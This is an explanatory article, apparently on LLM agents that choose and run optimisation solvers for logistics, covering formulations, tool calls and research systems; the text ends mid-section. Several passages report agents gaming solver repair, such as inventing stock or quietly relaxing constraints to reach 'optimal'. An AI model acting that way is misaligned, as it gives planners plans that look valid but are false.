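# Language-model agents that choose and run optimisation and simulation solvers for logistics

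## How a language model hands a logistics problem to a solver

Companies that move goods have long used mathematical software to decide which warehouse supplies which shop, in what order a van makes its stops and how much stock to keep. Programs that search for the best decision are called solvers, and widely used ones include Gurobi, SCIP and Google's OR-Tools. Normally a specialist turns the business problem into mathematics, writes the code and interprets the answer for the warehouse. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work. The newer systems are agents, which are language models that repeatedly call programs and read the results before taking the next step. Such an agent takes a logistics request in plain words, picks a solver or a simulator, passes it data and settings, runs it and reports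 a plan.

The methods come from operations research. *Operations Research & Analytics*, a page by the field's professional society, INFORMS, defines it as a scientific process for turning data into insights that lead to better decisions. NC State University's *What is Operations Research?* divides the work into identifying a problem, building a model of it, using the model and data to reach a solution, testing the solution, and putting it into practice. A solver does only the third step. The other steps call for judgement about the real warehouse, and an agent would take over much of that judgement.

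Logistics decisions fall into a few families. Routing determines which vehicle visits which customers and in what order, within load limits and delivery windows. Inventory planning sets how much of each product to hold and when to reorder, balancing the cost of storage against the cost of running out. Scheduling assigns jobs to time slots: trucks at loading docks, drivers on shifts, ships at terminals. Network design covers slow and expensive choices, such as where to open a depot and which region it should serve. Real problems span more than one family, since the location of a depot affects every route that starts from it.

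Before a solver can work on a logistics problem, somebody has to write a formulation, which consists of the variables (what the planner may decide), the constraints (what every acceptable plan must satisfy) and the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise). Practitioners usually call this a "model", which gets confusing once language models are involved.

Take a small case. Depot A holds 30 pallets and depot B holds 40. Stores 1, 2 and 3 need 20, 25 and 15 pallets. Sending one pallet from A costs 4 to store 1, 6 to store 2 and 9 to store 3; from B the same trips cost 5, 3 and 7. There are six things to decide, namely how many pallets go from each depot to each store. Write a1 for the number from A to store 1, b2 for the number from B to store 2, and so on. In the LP format, a plain-text notation that many solvers read, the formulation is:

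```
Minimize
 cost: 4 a1 + 6 a2 + 9 a3 + 5 b1 + 3 b2 + 7 b3
Subject To
 depot_A: a1 + a2 + a3 <= 30
 depot_B: b1 + b2 + b3 <= 40
 store_1: a1 + b1 = 20
 store_2: a2 + b2 = 25
 store_3: a3 + b3 = 15
End
```

In this notation a variable cannot go below zero unless the text allows it. The cheapest plan serves store 1 from A and the other two from B, at a cost of 20 × 4 + 25 × 3 + 15 × 7 = 260. Every store gets its pallets from whichever depot is cheaper for it, and B's 40 pallets are just enough. If B held only 35, five of store 3's pallets would have to come from A, at 2 more apiece, and the cost would rise to 270. With hundreds of depots and thousands of stores, many stores need the same limited stock, and nobody can find the cheapest plan by inspection.

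### Solvers and simulators

The two-depot formulation is a linear program: every line in it is a weighted sum, and the variables may take fractional values. The permitted plans therefore form a solid with flat sides, and a best plan is always at one of its corners. The best-known algorithm, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner, lowering the cost, until no neighbouring corner is cheaper. Even with very many variables, a linear programming solver that finishes quickly returns a plan and a proof that the formulation permits nothing better. For the depots, the proof is short enough to do by hand. No plan can serve store 1 for less than 4 a pallet, store 2 for less than 3 or store 3 for less than 7, so no plan can cost less than 80 + 75 + 105 = 260. Linear programming suits bulk flows and blending, where half a unit is either meaningful or harmless.

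A depot can't be half opened, so deciding whether to open one calls for mixed-integer programming, which keeps the weighted sums but requires some variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. Depot location and fleet sizing are typical uses. If opening depot B were a decision, a 0-or-1 variable y would stand for it, B's capacity line would become b1 + b2 + b3 <= 40 y, and the objective would gain B's fixed cost multiplied by y. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains the usual method, branch-and-bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that remains. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 5.7, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one requiring at most 5 and the other at least 6, and repeats the process in each. The best whole-number plan so far is the incumbent. When the aim is to minimise, the lowest value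 among the open branches is a bound that no plan can beat, and the distance between incumbent and bound is the optimality gap. A gap of zero proves the incumbent optimal. The number of branches can explode, making hard problems slow to solve, so planners often stop early and accept a plan with a known gap.

Constraint programming suits rules that are awkward to write as weighted sums, such as "these deliveries must all use different docks" or "these stops must form one closed tour". Each variable has a finite range of possible values. The solver removes values that a rule excludes, tries one of the remaining values when it can remove no more, and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. If it finishes, it guarantees either a best plan or a proof that no plan exists, as a mixed-integer solver does. Constraint programming works especially well for scheduling. One popular solver, CP-SAT,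 comes with OR-Tools. Krupke's *A Simple Example*, a chapter of a free primer on CP-SAT, warns that although the user states what a solution must look like and not how to find it, the way they state it can make a huge difference to whether the solver succeeds. This applies well beyond CP-SAT. Two correct formulations of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve, so an agent that writes its own can get the mathematics right and still produce one that is too slow to use.

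Heuristics look for a good plan quickly, without proving that it is the best one. They are useful in routing because the number of possible orders grows so fast. A vehicle with three stops has six possible orders, and one with 20 stops has about 2.4 quintillion, as Google notes in its guide to vehicle routing. OR-Tools builds a first set of routes by a simple rule, such as always driving next to the place that adds the least distance or time, and then improves them by small changes. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A metaheuristic adds rules that let the search move on from there. Google's list of routing options recommends one metaheuristic, guided local search, as generally the most efficient for vehicle routing. If the search finds a plan that satisfies the constraints in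 the formulation, the planner usually gets no indication of how far it is from the best. That may be acceptable for a large fleet that has to leave at six in the morning.

A discrete-event simulator estimates how a given plan would perform under stated assumptions, without searching for a better one. It plays out the plan as a sequence of events (a truck arrives, a dock comes free, a forklift breaks down), moving the clock from each event to the next and drawing uncertain durations at random. Because the durations are random, a single run is weak evidence. The two-depot plan empties depot B in one go, and a simulator could show how long the trucks would queue there if loading took anywhere between ten minutes and half an hour. Simulation fits problems where waiting and congestion decide the outcome, and planners often use it to test a plan that an optimisation solver produced.

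### One request through the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer lets it operate other software by specifying the available operations and their inputs. The model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request is called a tool call, and the software that gives the model tools, runs its calls and returns the results is called the harness. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the agent repeatedly evaluates, calls tools and receives results until the task is complete.

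Suppose a planner asks for the cheapest deliveries for tomorrow and attaches the stock, orders and freight rates of the two-depot case. The agent must first recognise this as an optimisation problem. In their survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research*, Wang and Li (2025) describe two steps for doing so. The agent parses the goal and the limited resources, then extracts the variables, the types of constraint and the objective. Here the goal is low cost and the limited resource is stock. The message is less clear about whether a store would accept a part delivery, so a careful agent asks, because the answer determines whether the store constraints are equations or inequalities.

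The model then chooses a tool from a list supplied by the harness. Each tool has a name, a description in words and a specification of its inputs. Suppose one tool, plan_shipments, wraps a transport formulation written by the company's analysts, and another runs a vehicle-routing solver. The request concerns quantities and mentions neither vehicles nor the order of stops, so plan_shipments fits. The model has little to base this choice on besides the descriptions and whatever its training data contained about solvers, so some designers take the choice away from it. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) connects language models to three solving systems but lets the user select one per session with a command-line setting, because instructions for all three would lengthen the prompt, raise the cost and possibly confuse the model.

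Having chosen, the agent fills in the arguments. For the imagined tool the call looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "plan_shipments",
  "arguments": {
    "supply": {"A": 30, "B": 40},
    "demand": {"1": 20, "2": 25, "3": 15},
    "unit_cost": {
      "A": {"1": 4, "2": 6, "3": 9},
      "B": {"1": 5, "2": 3, "3": 7}
    },
    "time_limit_seconds": 60
  }
}
```

The harness runs the program behind the name and returns what comes out:

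```json
{
  "status": "OPTIMAL",
  "objective": 260,
  "shipments": {"A": {"1": 20}, "B": {"2": 25, "3": 15}}
}
```

The agent reads the status first, because it shows whether there is a plan to report. Here there is one, and the agent can say that it sends 20 pallets from A to store 1, 25 from B to store 2 and 15 from B to store 3, at a cost of 260. This leaves ten pallets at A and none at B.

After other results, the agent has to go through the loop again. If the tool had rejected the call because the cost from B to store 3 was missing, the agent could look up the cost in the attachment and resend the call. If store 2 had ordered 40 pallets instead of 25, total demand would be 75 against a stock of 70, and the solver would return "infeasible". Resending the call would not fix this, because a store has to go five pallets short. Choosing which store is a business decision, and an agent makes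 that decision itself if it loosens a constraint to get a plan without telling anyone.

### Ready-made tools, written code and the Model Context Protocol

Developers can connect a harness to its tools however they like, but most of the industry has settled on a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic launched it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) for the current version, dated 28 July. MCP is useful for logistics because whoever maintains a solver can write one MCP server for it, and any agent whose harness supports the protocol can then use it.

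Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes two main messages. The first, tools/list, fetches the available tools with their descriptions and input schemas, which state in machine-readable form what arguments each tool takes and their types. The second, tools/call, carries a tool's name and arguments, as in the example above. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, from which a language model is less likely to recover. A bad value, such as a delivery date in the past, produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so that the model can correct the argument and retry. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A schema can require that B's stock be a number, but it can't check whether the correct number is 30 or 40.

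Long solver runs are somewhat difficult to handle through the protocol. MCP-Solver waited for the solver to finish, and a 30-second limit was enough for Szeider's tests, but a large routing or network problem may take hours. An official extension called Tasks now lets the client start a job and check later whether it has finished. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so a server that stores a half-built formulation between calls must give the agent an identifier for it, which the agent must include in each later call.

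MCP does not specify how much of the method the agent writes, and systems differ widely. With plan_shipments, the agent supplies only data, because analysts fixed the formulation and solver beforehand. With a general solving tool, the agent also writes the formulation. ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) announced one such tool in November. It accepts a formulation as text, much like the one printed above, and returns the state, the objective value and each variable's value by name. If the text is invalid, the error message identifies the line and explains what to write instead. The free version is limited to 1,000 variables or constraints and 60 seconds. With MCP-Solver, the agent also writes the formulation, but it adds, replaces or deletes one item at a time, such as a variable or a constraint. The server checks the formulation after every edit and rejects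 any edit that makes it invalid.

At the other extreme, the agent writes an entire program. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) gives a language model one main tool, a Python session that keeps its variables between calls. The model writes a formulation with a constraint-programming library, runs it, reads the output or error message, and changes the code. It can also try the formulation on a smaller instance first or write its own check of the answer. With the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in the CP-Bench benchmark in each of three runs, executing code between one and 28 times per problem. Szeider had first clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference solutions, so the result is not comparable with the 70% that earlier researchers reached with GPT-4-turbo and a fixed sequence of prompts. The problems are also mostly compact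 puzzles and textbook cases with the data supplied, which are easier to work with than a company's order system.

In *ORThought*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes code to solve logistics problems but always follows the same stages. One agent identifies the objective, variables and constraints, in that order, then writes out the mathematics and turns it into Python code for Gurobi. A second agent runs the code and repairs it when it fails. They chose this design over systems in which several agents negotiate their own division of labour, because they think such systems waste computation and let one agent's error spread to the others.

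*ASP-Bench* (February 2026) compared the two styles directly on problems in answer set programming, a logic-based relative of constraint programming. An agent with general code execution needed significantly fewer tool calls than one confined to item-by-item editing. However, the editing tools keep the state of the formulation open to inspection and make some syntax mistakes impossible, such as mismatched quotation marks where one language is embedded in another. Neither interface checks whether a constraint is the one the business needs.

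### What a solver's status means

Every solver ends its run with a status. The names vary, but five outcomes cover most of what an agent will meet.

| Status | What it means for the formulation as passed | In the two-depot case |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The solver has a plan and a proof that no permitted plan is better, within small numerical tolerances | The plan costing 260 |
| Feasible | The solver has a plan that satisfies every constraint, without proof that it is the best | Stores 1 and 3 from B, store 2 from A, costing 355 |
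| Infeasible | No plan satisfies all the constraints together | Store 2 orders 40 pallets, and demand exceeds stock |
| Unbounded | The objective can improve without limit | Shipments may go below zero, and the cost falls for ever |
| Time limit | The solver ran out of time, with or without a plan in hand | Implausible at this size |

An unbounded result nearly always means a constraint is missing, since no real depot can make unlimited savings. In the table's example, an agent has allowed negative shipments. The solver can then send extra pallets from A to store 1 and from B to store 2, and balance them with negative pallets on the other two routes, saving 4 each time it does this.

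Status codes differ between solvers, and an agent that has learnt one solver's conventions can misread another's. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists one code for a problem that is either infeasible or unbounded, and another for reaching the time limit, which leaves the caller to check whether a usable plan exists. When CP-SAT runs out of time, it reports "feasible" if it found a plan and "unknown" if it did not. It has no "unbounded" status, because all its variables have limits. As Krupke points out, CP-SAT also returns "optimal" for any plan that satisfies the constraints if the formulation has no objective. If an agent left the cost objective out of the two-depot problem, CP-SAT could label the plan costing 355 "optimal". OR-Tools' routing solver returns "success" when the search ended well, but because the search is heuristic, this does not prove the plan is optimal. Wrappers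 can also lose information. The code that ORThought generates returns the same empty value for infeasible and unbounded problems, so the agent cannot tell from that value whether the problem has too many constraints or too few.

When there is a gap between the plan's cost and the solver's bound, the agent should report it to the planner. If the solver stopped with the 355 plan and a bound of 260, the best plan costs between 260 and 355, so the planner may be overpaying by as much as 95. She can't know that if the agent gives her only the plan and its cost.

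Even when read correctly, "optimal" applies only to the formulation the solver received. According to the ojAlgo announcement, a solver does not guess, and its "optimal" is a proven optimum. That is true of the formulation, but the proof does not cover a stock figure that the agent copied wrongly or a store's Monday closure that is missing from the constraints. "Feasible" is limited in the same way, because a dispatcher needs a plan that satisfies every hard constraint of the real operation, including those that nobody wrote down.

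### Who should choose the method

It hardly matters who picks the method for the two-depot problem, since almost any solver returns 260 instantly. It matters a great deal when a problem has hundreds of stores, delivery windows, uncertain loading times and half a dozen solvers to choose from. Opinions differ on how much to leave to the agent in such cases.

Some people think the agent should write the formulation, choose the solver, write the code and revise all of it based on the results. They argue that logistics problems vary too much for any fixed set of tools, and that current language models program well enough to do without one.

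Others would confine the agent to tools that experts have built and tested. The agent then translates the request into arguments and explains the answer, while people who know the operation control the formulation. But a request outside the toolset gets no plan until somebody extends the toolset.

A third camp holds that solvers should be chosen by measurement. A company would run the candidate solvers on many instances of its own problems, record cost and running time, and use those records to pick either the solver that does best on average or a different one for each type of instance. It would rely on a language model's opinion about which solver is suitable only if that gave better results than choosing from the records.

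## The case for letting the agent build the whole method

The argument for letting agents build the whole method starts with organisations that have no analysts. AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell (2024), in *OptiMUS*, cite a survey in which 81% of the users of Gurobi's commercial solver had advanced degrees, and 49% of those had one in operations research. They think a lack of such expertise keeps supermarkets, small towns and charities from using solvers. A set of expert-built tools helps such an organisation only if it includes the right one, whereas an agent that builds its own method could help with any problem that arose.

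Ready-made tools also tend to fit a request only approximately. *NEMO* (Song, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a benchmark problem about famine relief. Region 3 has 396 tons of food to spare and Region 6 has 137, while four other regions are short by 498 tons between them, most of it in Region 2. The problem gives a cost for moving food between every pair of regions. An agent could choose the plan_shipments tool from the two-depot case, which sends goods from places with stock to places that need them, but only directly. Moving a ton from Region 3 to Region 2 costs 39 directly and 6 + 11 = 17 through Region 6. The cheapest plan costs 15,840 with direct shipments only and 8,090 with relays. The tool would return 15,840 and label it "optimal". An agent that writes its own formulation can allow relays by requiring that what each region holds, plus what comes in, minus what goes out, covers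 its need.

The argument gets stronger as problems grow, because experts seldom give a solver a very large problem in one piece. Suppose vans supply three stores, and a linear program has a variable for each route it considers. It starts with three separate trips, which cost 10, 12 and 14, or 36 in all. Solving it also gives a price for serving each store, in this case 10, 12 and 14. A second program then searches for a route that costs less than the sum of its stores' prices. One van could visit stores 1 and 2 for 15, which is less than 10 + 12 = 22, so that route is added to the first program, and the next solution costs 15 + 14 = 29. The two steps repeat until the second program finds no such route. With thousands of stores, the first program then needs only a tiny share of the possible routes.

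This technique is column generation. Combined with branch-and-bound and extra constraints that tighten the bound, it becomes branch-and-price-and-cut. Barnhart, Hane and Vance used that method in 2000 to send many different goods through one network. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a competition with a prize pool for agents that design operations-research algorithms, cites their paper. If a harness offers only finished solvers, the agent cannot add the second program unless somebody foresaw the need for it.

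*Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) describes OPT-Master, an agent built around this freedom. Its programs can call a solver, run a metaheuristic or use a neural network trained for such problems. It tries several strategies in parallel and derives new ones from two or more earlier ones. Its developers say it cuts weeks of expert modelling and tuning to hours.

Song and colleagues add an argument based on how analysts work. Analysts usually revise their first formulation because objectives change and new restrictions appear. Someone who knows the operation also looks at each plan, imagines running it and notices what would go wrong. An agent that can run code can go through a similar cycle in minutes.

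### From OptiMUS to coding agents

OptiMUS dates from February 2024, and much of its design is meant to keep prompts short, because the language models of the time made more mistakes as their input grew. It starts by turning the request into a structured record, with a separate item for each constraint and for the objective. For the two-depot case, the record would describe depot stock as a parameter with a symbol, a shape (one number per depot) and a definition in words. The stock figures themselves, 30 and 40, would go into a separate data file, so the model wouldn't have to copy them even if a larger problem had thousands.

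A manager agent then decides, turn by turn, which of three other agents should work next. The formulator writes the mathematics for an item, and the programmer turns that into Python code for Gurobi. The evaluator runs the code and, if there is an error, flags the item that caused it. OptiMUS also keeps a connection graph, which records which parameters and variables each item uses. If the code for one constraint crashes because it looks for a fifth entry in a list of four, the programmer gets that constraint, its data and the error message, but not the rest of the program.

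AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues tested OptiMUS with GPT-4. They reported gains over earlier methods of more than 20% on easy problems and more than 30% on NLP4LP, their own set of 67 longer problems from textbooks and lecture notes. According to Wang and Li, a later version added an agent that looks for special structure in a problem, and this version can also call subroutines inside advanced solvers. With these changes, OptiMUS had begun to choose methods as well as write constraints.

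In OR-LLM-Agent (2025), the language model works without a manager. It writes the mathematics and then the code, which runs in an isolated environment. If the code fails, the model uses the error message to repair it. If the code runs but the solver finds no feasible solution, the agent corrects the mathematics. On its own benchmark of 83 real-world problems, every program ran and 85% of the answers were right, ahead of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking working alone. About one program in seven therefore ran without error but gave a wrong answer. Song and colleagues list its score as only 36% on IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from case studies in manufacturing, supply chains and finance.

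NEMO, from January 2026, leaves all the programming to general-purpose coding agents. These can already write, run and debug software, so NEMO did not need a purpose-built debugging stage. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, first writes five structured descriptions of the request. The system keeps the three that agree best with the others, giving the most weight to agreement on constraints, and o3 picks one of them. o3 then ranks the available solvers and explains the ranking. A coding agent, OpenHands running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes three separate optimisation programs, guided by examples from a memory of 3,000 solved problems. The system then takes a vote across the programs' results, first on the solver's status and then on the objective value.

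Separately, a coding agent writes a program that takes a finished plan, tests it against each constraint and adds up its cost. Song and colleagues call this a simulator, although it is a checker and has none of the queues and random times of a discrete-event simulator. A plan passes if the checker finds no violation and if

```
|checker's cost - solver's cost| <= 0.000000001 + 0.000001 × |solver's cost|
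```

For the 260 plan, the two costs may differ by about 0.00026. If the plan fails, the optimisation agent receives a report of the violated constraints or the cost mismatch, revises its program and tries again, up to three times. The approach assumes that a checker is easier to write than an optimiser. Testing whether depot B ships more than it holds takes one line of ordinary code, while a solver needs every rule written in the mathematical form it accepts.

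Song and colleagues tested NEMO on nine benchmarks. It scored 90.4% on OptiBench, where the best earlier result was 82.3%, and 63% on IndustryOR, where the previous best was 44%. They count it first or tied for first on eight of the nine, but that count includes results on versions of the benchmarks that other teams had cleaned up. On the original versions, it leads or ties on seven. LLMOPT, a model trained specially for optimisation, scores 85.8% on the harder half of a benchmark called MAMO, compared with NEMO's 72.0%. The rival scores come from each system's own publication, using whatever language model its developers chose. On BWOR, a set of 82 textbook problems, NEMO and the much simpler OR-LLM-Agent both score 82.9%.

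### Repairing crashes and misreadings

A crash is the easiest failure to repair. The error message usually gives the line and the kind of mistake, and the agent can check its fix by running the code again. Infeasibility gives the agent less information, but still a good deal. Gurobi can compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. In the two-depot case with store 2 ordering 40 pallets, that set contains all five constraints.

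The set shows the agent the conflict but not how to resolve it. If the agent raises depot B's stock figure to 45, the solver returns "optimal", but the plan ships five pallets that do not exist.

Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang measured this kind of repair in January in *Solver-in-the-Loop* (2026). They made working linear programs infeasible, then gave models the code and the conflicting constraints. A model could ask for more information, relax or drop a constraint, or rewrite code, and Gurobi ran again after each repair. Among the commercial models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, each reaching "optimal" within five steps on 86.2% of 450 problems. But when the models named the constraints in conflict, o4-mini found 47.8% of them on average and Claude Sonnet 4 50.1%. Ao and colleagues interpret a high repair rate with a low diagnosis score as a sign of lucky fixes. That may be a little harsh,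 since an analyst can repair a conflict among ten constraints after spotting one wrong number. Still, their repair rate counts any change that gets the solver to "optimal", even if the model made up five pallets to get there.

They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, first on successful repairs and then with rewards based on the solver's results. It reached 95.3% within five steps and named 62.4% of the conflicting constraints. The reward had to penalise changes to constraints outside the conflict, because otherwise models often reached "optimal" through an indirect fix that hid the original mistake. *ORLoopBench*, the conference version of the work, raises the best commercial result to 92.4%. It also reports that when a model rewrites a whole mixed-integer formulation instead of repairing it in place, the new one can be feasible and yet solve a different problem.

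A misread requirement produces no error message. NEMO's checker is meant for such cases, and it does catch mistakes that the optimisation agent makes and the checker's author avoids. But both programs start from the same structured description, so they can share a misreading. If o3 misread the famine problem as allowing only direct shipments of food, the optimiser would return 15,840, the checker would add up the shipments and get the same figure, and the plan would pass.

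This seems to happen often. On three of the benchmarks, with 348 problems in all, NEMO made a second attempt on only 15, and 11 of these ended with the right answer. Song and colleagues read the low number as a sign that the first attempts were good. Yet the full system got 108 problems wrong, so at least 104 wrong answers went through without a second attempt. Some of these came from faults in the benchmarks, but the system still missed nearly 40 problems on cleaned-up versions of the same three sets. In IndustryOR, wrong or missing constraints made up 42% of its modelling errors, the largest share.

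An agent can at least avoid working out the same repair twice. *Escaping the Sisyphus Dilemma* describes a system that stores each correction with its diagnosis and the fixes to avoid, then retrieves this record when similar code fails in a similar way. Accuracy on complex tasks rose by 8.45%, and the agent needed about a quarter fewer exchanges. Because the system looks up corrections partly by the solver's error trace, it should help most with failures that produce one.

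### How much comes from the design

If the gains came only from better language models, elaborate agents would be useful only until the models improved. Song and colleagues tested NEMO on three benchmarks, adding one component at a time, then replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the coding agent. The scores are for the original benchmarks.

| Version of NEMO | OptMATH-Bench (166 problems) | BWOR (82) | IndustryOR (100) |
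|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 59.6% | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| Checker added | 63.2% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| Solved examples added | 63.9% | 80.4% | 62.0% |
| Choice among five descriptions added | 64.5% | 82.9% | 63.0% |
| Several optimisation programs added | 65.7% | 82.9% | 63.0% |
| Same design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 86.6% | 65.0% |

The added parts contribute 6.1, 11.0 and 3.0 percentage points, and the newer model contributes 2.4, 3.7 and 2.0. On these figures, design matters more than one step up in the coding model. The difference is uncertain, though, since three points on IndustryOR are three problems, and Song and colleagues did not repeat their runs because of the cost. The swap also left o3 to read the request, which is the step where a misreading would start. Using a stronger model for that step might have improved results more.

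The agent in the first row already runs and debugs its own code, so the table can't show what the execute-and-repair loop contributes. No one tested NEMO without the solver ranking, so it's unclear whether its choice of solver made any difference.

Solved examples can reduce accuracy if they are too similar to one another. NEMO looks for past problems similar to the new one, but penalises candidates that resemble examples it has already selected. Without this penalty, accuracy on IndustryOR fell from 63% to 52%, lower than with no examples. Song and colleagues think near-identical examples are redundant. They may also lead the agent to copy a familiar formulation onto a problem that differs in some important way, which would be worrying in a system promoted for its flexibility.

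### Unfamiliar problems

The famine problem is typical of these benchmarks in that its text gives all the numbers and ends with a single question. A standard network-flow tool would solve it, including the relays. High scores on such problems show that an agent can translate a clear description into mathematics, which is a real achievement, but they are weak evidence that it can invent a method when no standard one fits. The models may also have seen some of the problems in training. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues acknowledge that the textbooks behind NLP4LP could have been in the training data. Song and colleagues found no duplicates between their test problems and NEMO's memory, but that check did not cover the training data of o3 and Claude.

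*FrontierOR* (May 2026) comes closer to testing the claim about custom algorithms. It gives a language model a description of a large, realistic problem and asks for a program that can compete with a human-verified Gurobi program. The models' programs usually ran, but as the problems grew, they had trouble producing feasible, good-quality plans. The best single-attempt score was 39% on a measure that combines quality and time. The paper attributes the weak results to the choice of formulation as well as the algorithms and the code. An agent that could run and revise its program might well do better, so the result doesn't refute the case for agents, but it suggests that choosing a method for a large problem is much harder than translating a small one.

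On a puzzle about packing 26 circles, OPT-Master took hours to find a heuristic that beat AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. The same heuristic worked for 32 circles without redesign. But geometry fixes the rules of a packing puzzle and a program can test any answer exactly, whereas much of the difficulty in a warehouse is finding out what the rules are.

For a company without analysts, then, the agent has to choose a method that works and write a formulation that matches the operation, on problems unlike those it has seen and with nobody around who can read the code. NEMO's results don't reach that standard. Even on the cleaned-up IndustryOR and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 76.4%, only 1.4 points more than with the older model. Song and colleagues describe NEMO as decision support that needs human oversight and ask users to keep validating its output.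 A charity's dispatcher can do some of that validation. She would notice a truck routed over a closed bridge. But if she were shown the famine plan that costs 15,840, she would see every region fed and would probably approve it, with no way of knowing that sending food through Region 6 would have cost about half as much.

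## The case for confining the agent to tools that experts have built

An operations researcher can check a formulation that a dispatcher can't, and if the formulation stays the same from day to day, one thorough check covers many days of use. An analyst can write the famine formulation with relays included, test it on past shipments, ask the drivers what it leaves out and tune it until it solves quickly. After that, a language model only has to turn each request into new figures, an added constraint or a call to an approved program, so it can't leave out the relays by mistake.

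Confining the agent to expert-built tools leaves it fewer ways to fail. An agent that writes the two-depot problem from scratch can make a mistake in the objective, in any of the five constraints or in the code around them. An agent that calls plan_shipments can only pass wrong figures, and it has little chance to do that if the tool reads stock and freight rates straight from the company's database. The agent's changes are also small enough for a planner to read, such as "no shipments from depot B to store 3", whereas she may not follow a thousand lines of Python. If the figures stay in the database, the company also doesn't have to send them to whoever runs the language model.

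Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, drawn from their work at Microsoft. In their experience, language models could formulate optimisation problems for simple supply chains but could not reliably do so for a complex industrial one. They also had no adequate tool for checking a complete formulation or finding what was missing from it. Formulation should become more reliable as models improve, but the checking problem may remain, because a better model still can't prove that its constraints match how the warehouse operates.

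### One question through OptiGuide

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates OptiGuide, Microsoft's first system of this kind, with a coffee company that has three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. Experts have already written the company's mixed-integer program, and Gurobi has produced a plan. A user then asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.

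A program called the coder builds a prompt around the question. It adds example questions with the code that answers them, and documentation for helper functions that the company's engineers have written. The language model replies with code that adds one constraint:

```python
model.addConstr(x['supplier1', 'roastery2'] == 0)
```

A second program, the safeguard, checks the code and, if it is invalid, requests a fix or reports an error. Gurobi then solves the whole problem again with the extra constraint. The interpreter passes the results back to the language model, which describes the new plan and compares its cost with that of the old plan.

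In the two-depot case, a user might similarly ask what happens if the road from depot B to store 3 closes. The language model would add the line b3 = 0. Store 3's 15 pallets then have to come from A, which leaves A with 15 for store 1, so B sends the other five. The cost rises from 260 to 295. To add the line, the language model would need the meaning of b3, but not the stocks, the orders or the freight rates.

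The agent can still get the one line wrong. If it wrote a3 = 0, closing the road from A instead, the code would be valid and the solver would return "optimal" at 260, because the original plan never used that road. The agent would then tell the planner that the closure adds no cost. Li and colleagues saw mistakes of this kind, where the code ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong name.

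They also claim that the company's data never reaches the language model. This is true of the input data, but the interpreter passes the model the solver's results, including the new plan and its cost. To keep those private too, a company would need to write the answer from a template.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on five problems, including depot location, staff assignment and the coffee company. They generated groups of similar questions by varying the names in a template, and had GPT reword some of the questions. A model passed a group only if it answered every question in it correctly, so its success rate on single questions was probably higher than its score. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 passed 59% of the groups. The table gives its scores with randomly chosen examples.

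| Examples in the prompt | Examples of the same type of question | Examples of other types only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 66% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% |

For unfamiliar questions, choosing the examples most similar to the question worked slightly worse than choosing at random (80% against 84% with ten examples). Li and colleagues suggest that random choice gives the model more varied examples to learn from.

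### What Microsoft deployed

Microsoft built OptiGuide for its Azure cloud supply chain, which ships servers from warehouses to data centres. For each order, an optimiser chooses the hardware supplier, the delivery date and the place in the data centre. In 2023 it took in about 500 megabytes of data and ran every hour. Planners who wanted to know why it had made a decision, or what a change would cost, had to ask the engineers. One what-if question could occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

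Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe two tools that Microsoft later put into use. The first compares successive versions of the demand plan and emails planners a report on what changed, who changed it and why, for example that demand fell because a new generation of hardware needs fewer servers. This analysis used to take about a week and now takes minutes. The second tool answers questions about the delivery plan, such as how much more it would cost to deliver a cluster of servers a week earlier. It handles only the most common types of what-if question, which the interface shows to planners. Microsoft monitors its use and adds types over time.

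Before release, the developers wrote test questions for each application, some with bad grammar and some unusual for the field. They tried several models, including GPT-4 and fine-tuned versions of the smaller Llama-2 and Phi-2. The deployed version uses GPT-4 and answers correctly about 90% of the time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues don't report how many of the errors are visible failures and how many are plausible wrong answers, although a planner can recover from a visible failure much more easily.

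They estimate that the second tool saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating delivery plans. That is useful, but they also say that answers now take minutes instead of days, which suggests a much larger saving. One likely explanation for the gap is that many investigations involve questions the tool doesn't support, or work that continues after it answers.

### How SmartAPS finds a tool

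OptiGuide's language model still writes a little code. *SmartAPS* (Yu, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design from Huawei, in which the language model writes none. The design is for factory planners who use an advanced planning system, which is software for drawing up and revising production plans. These planners depend on operations-research consultants for most analyses, and the consultants' fees make such a system too expensive for many firms.

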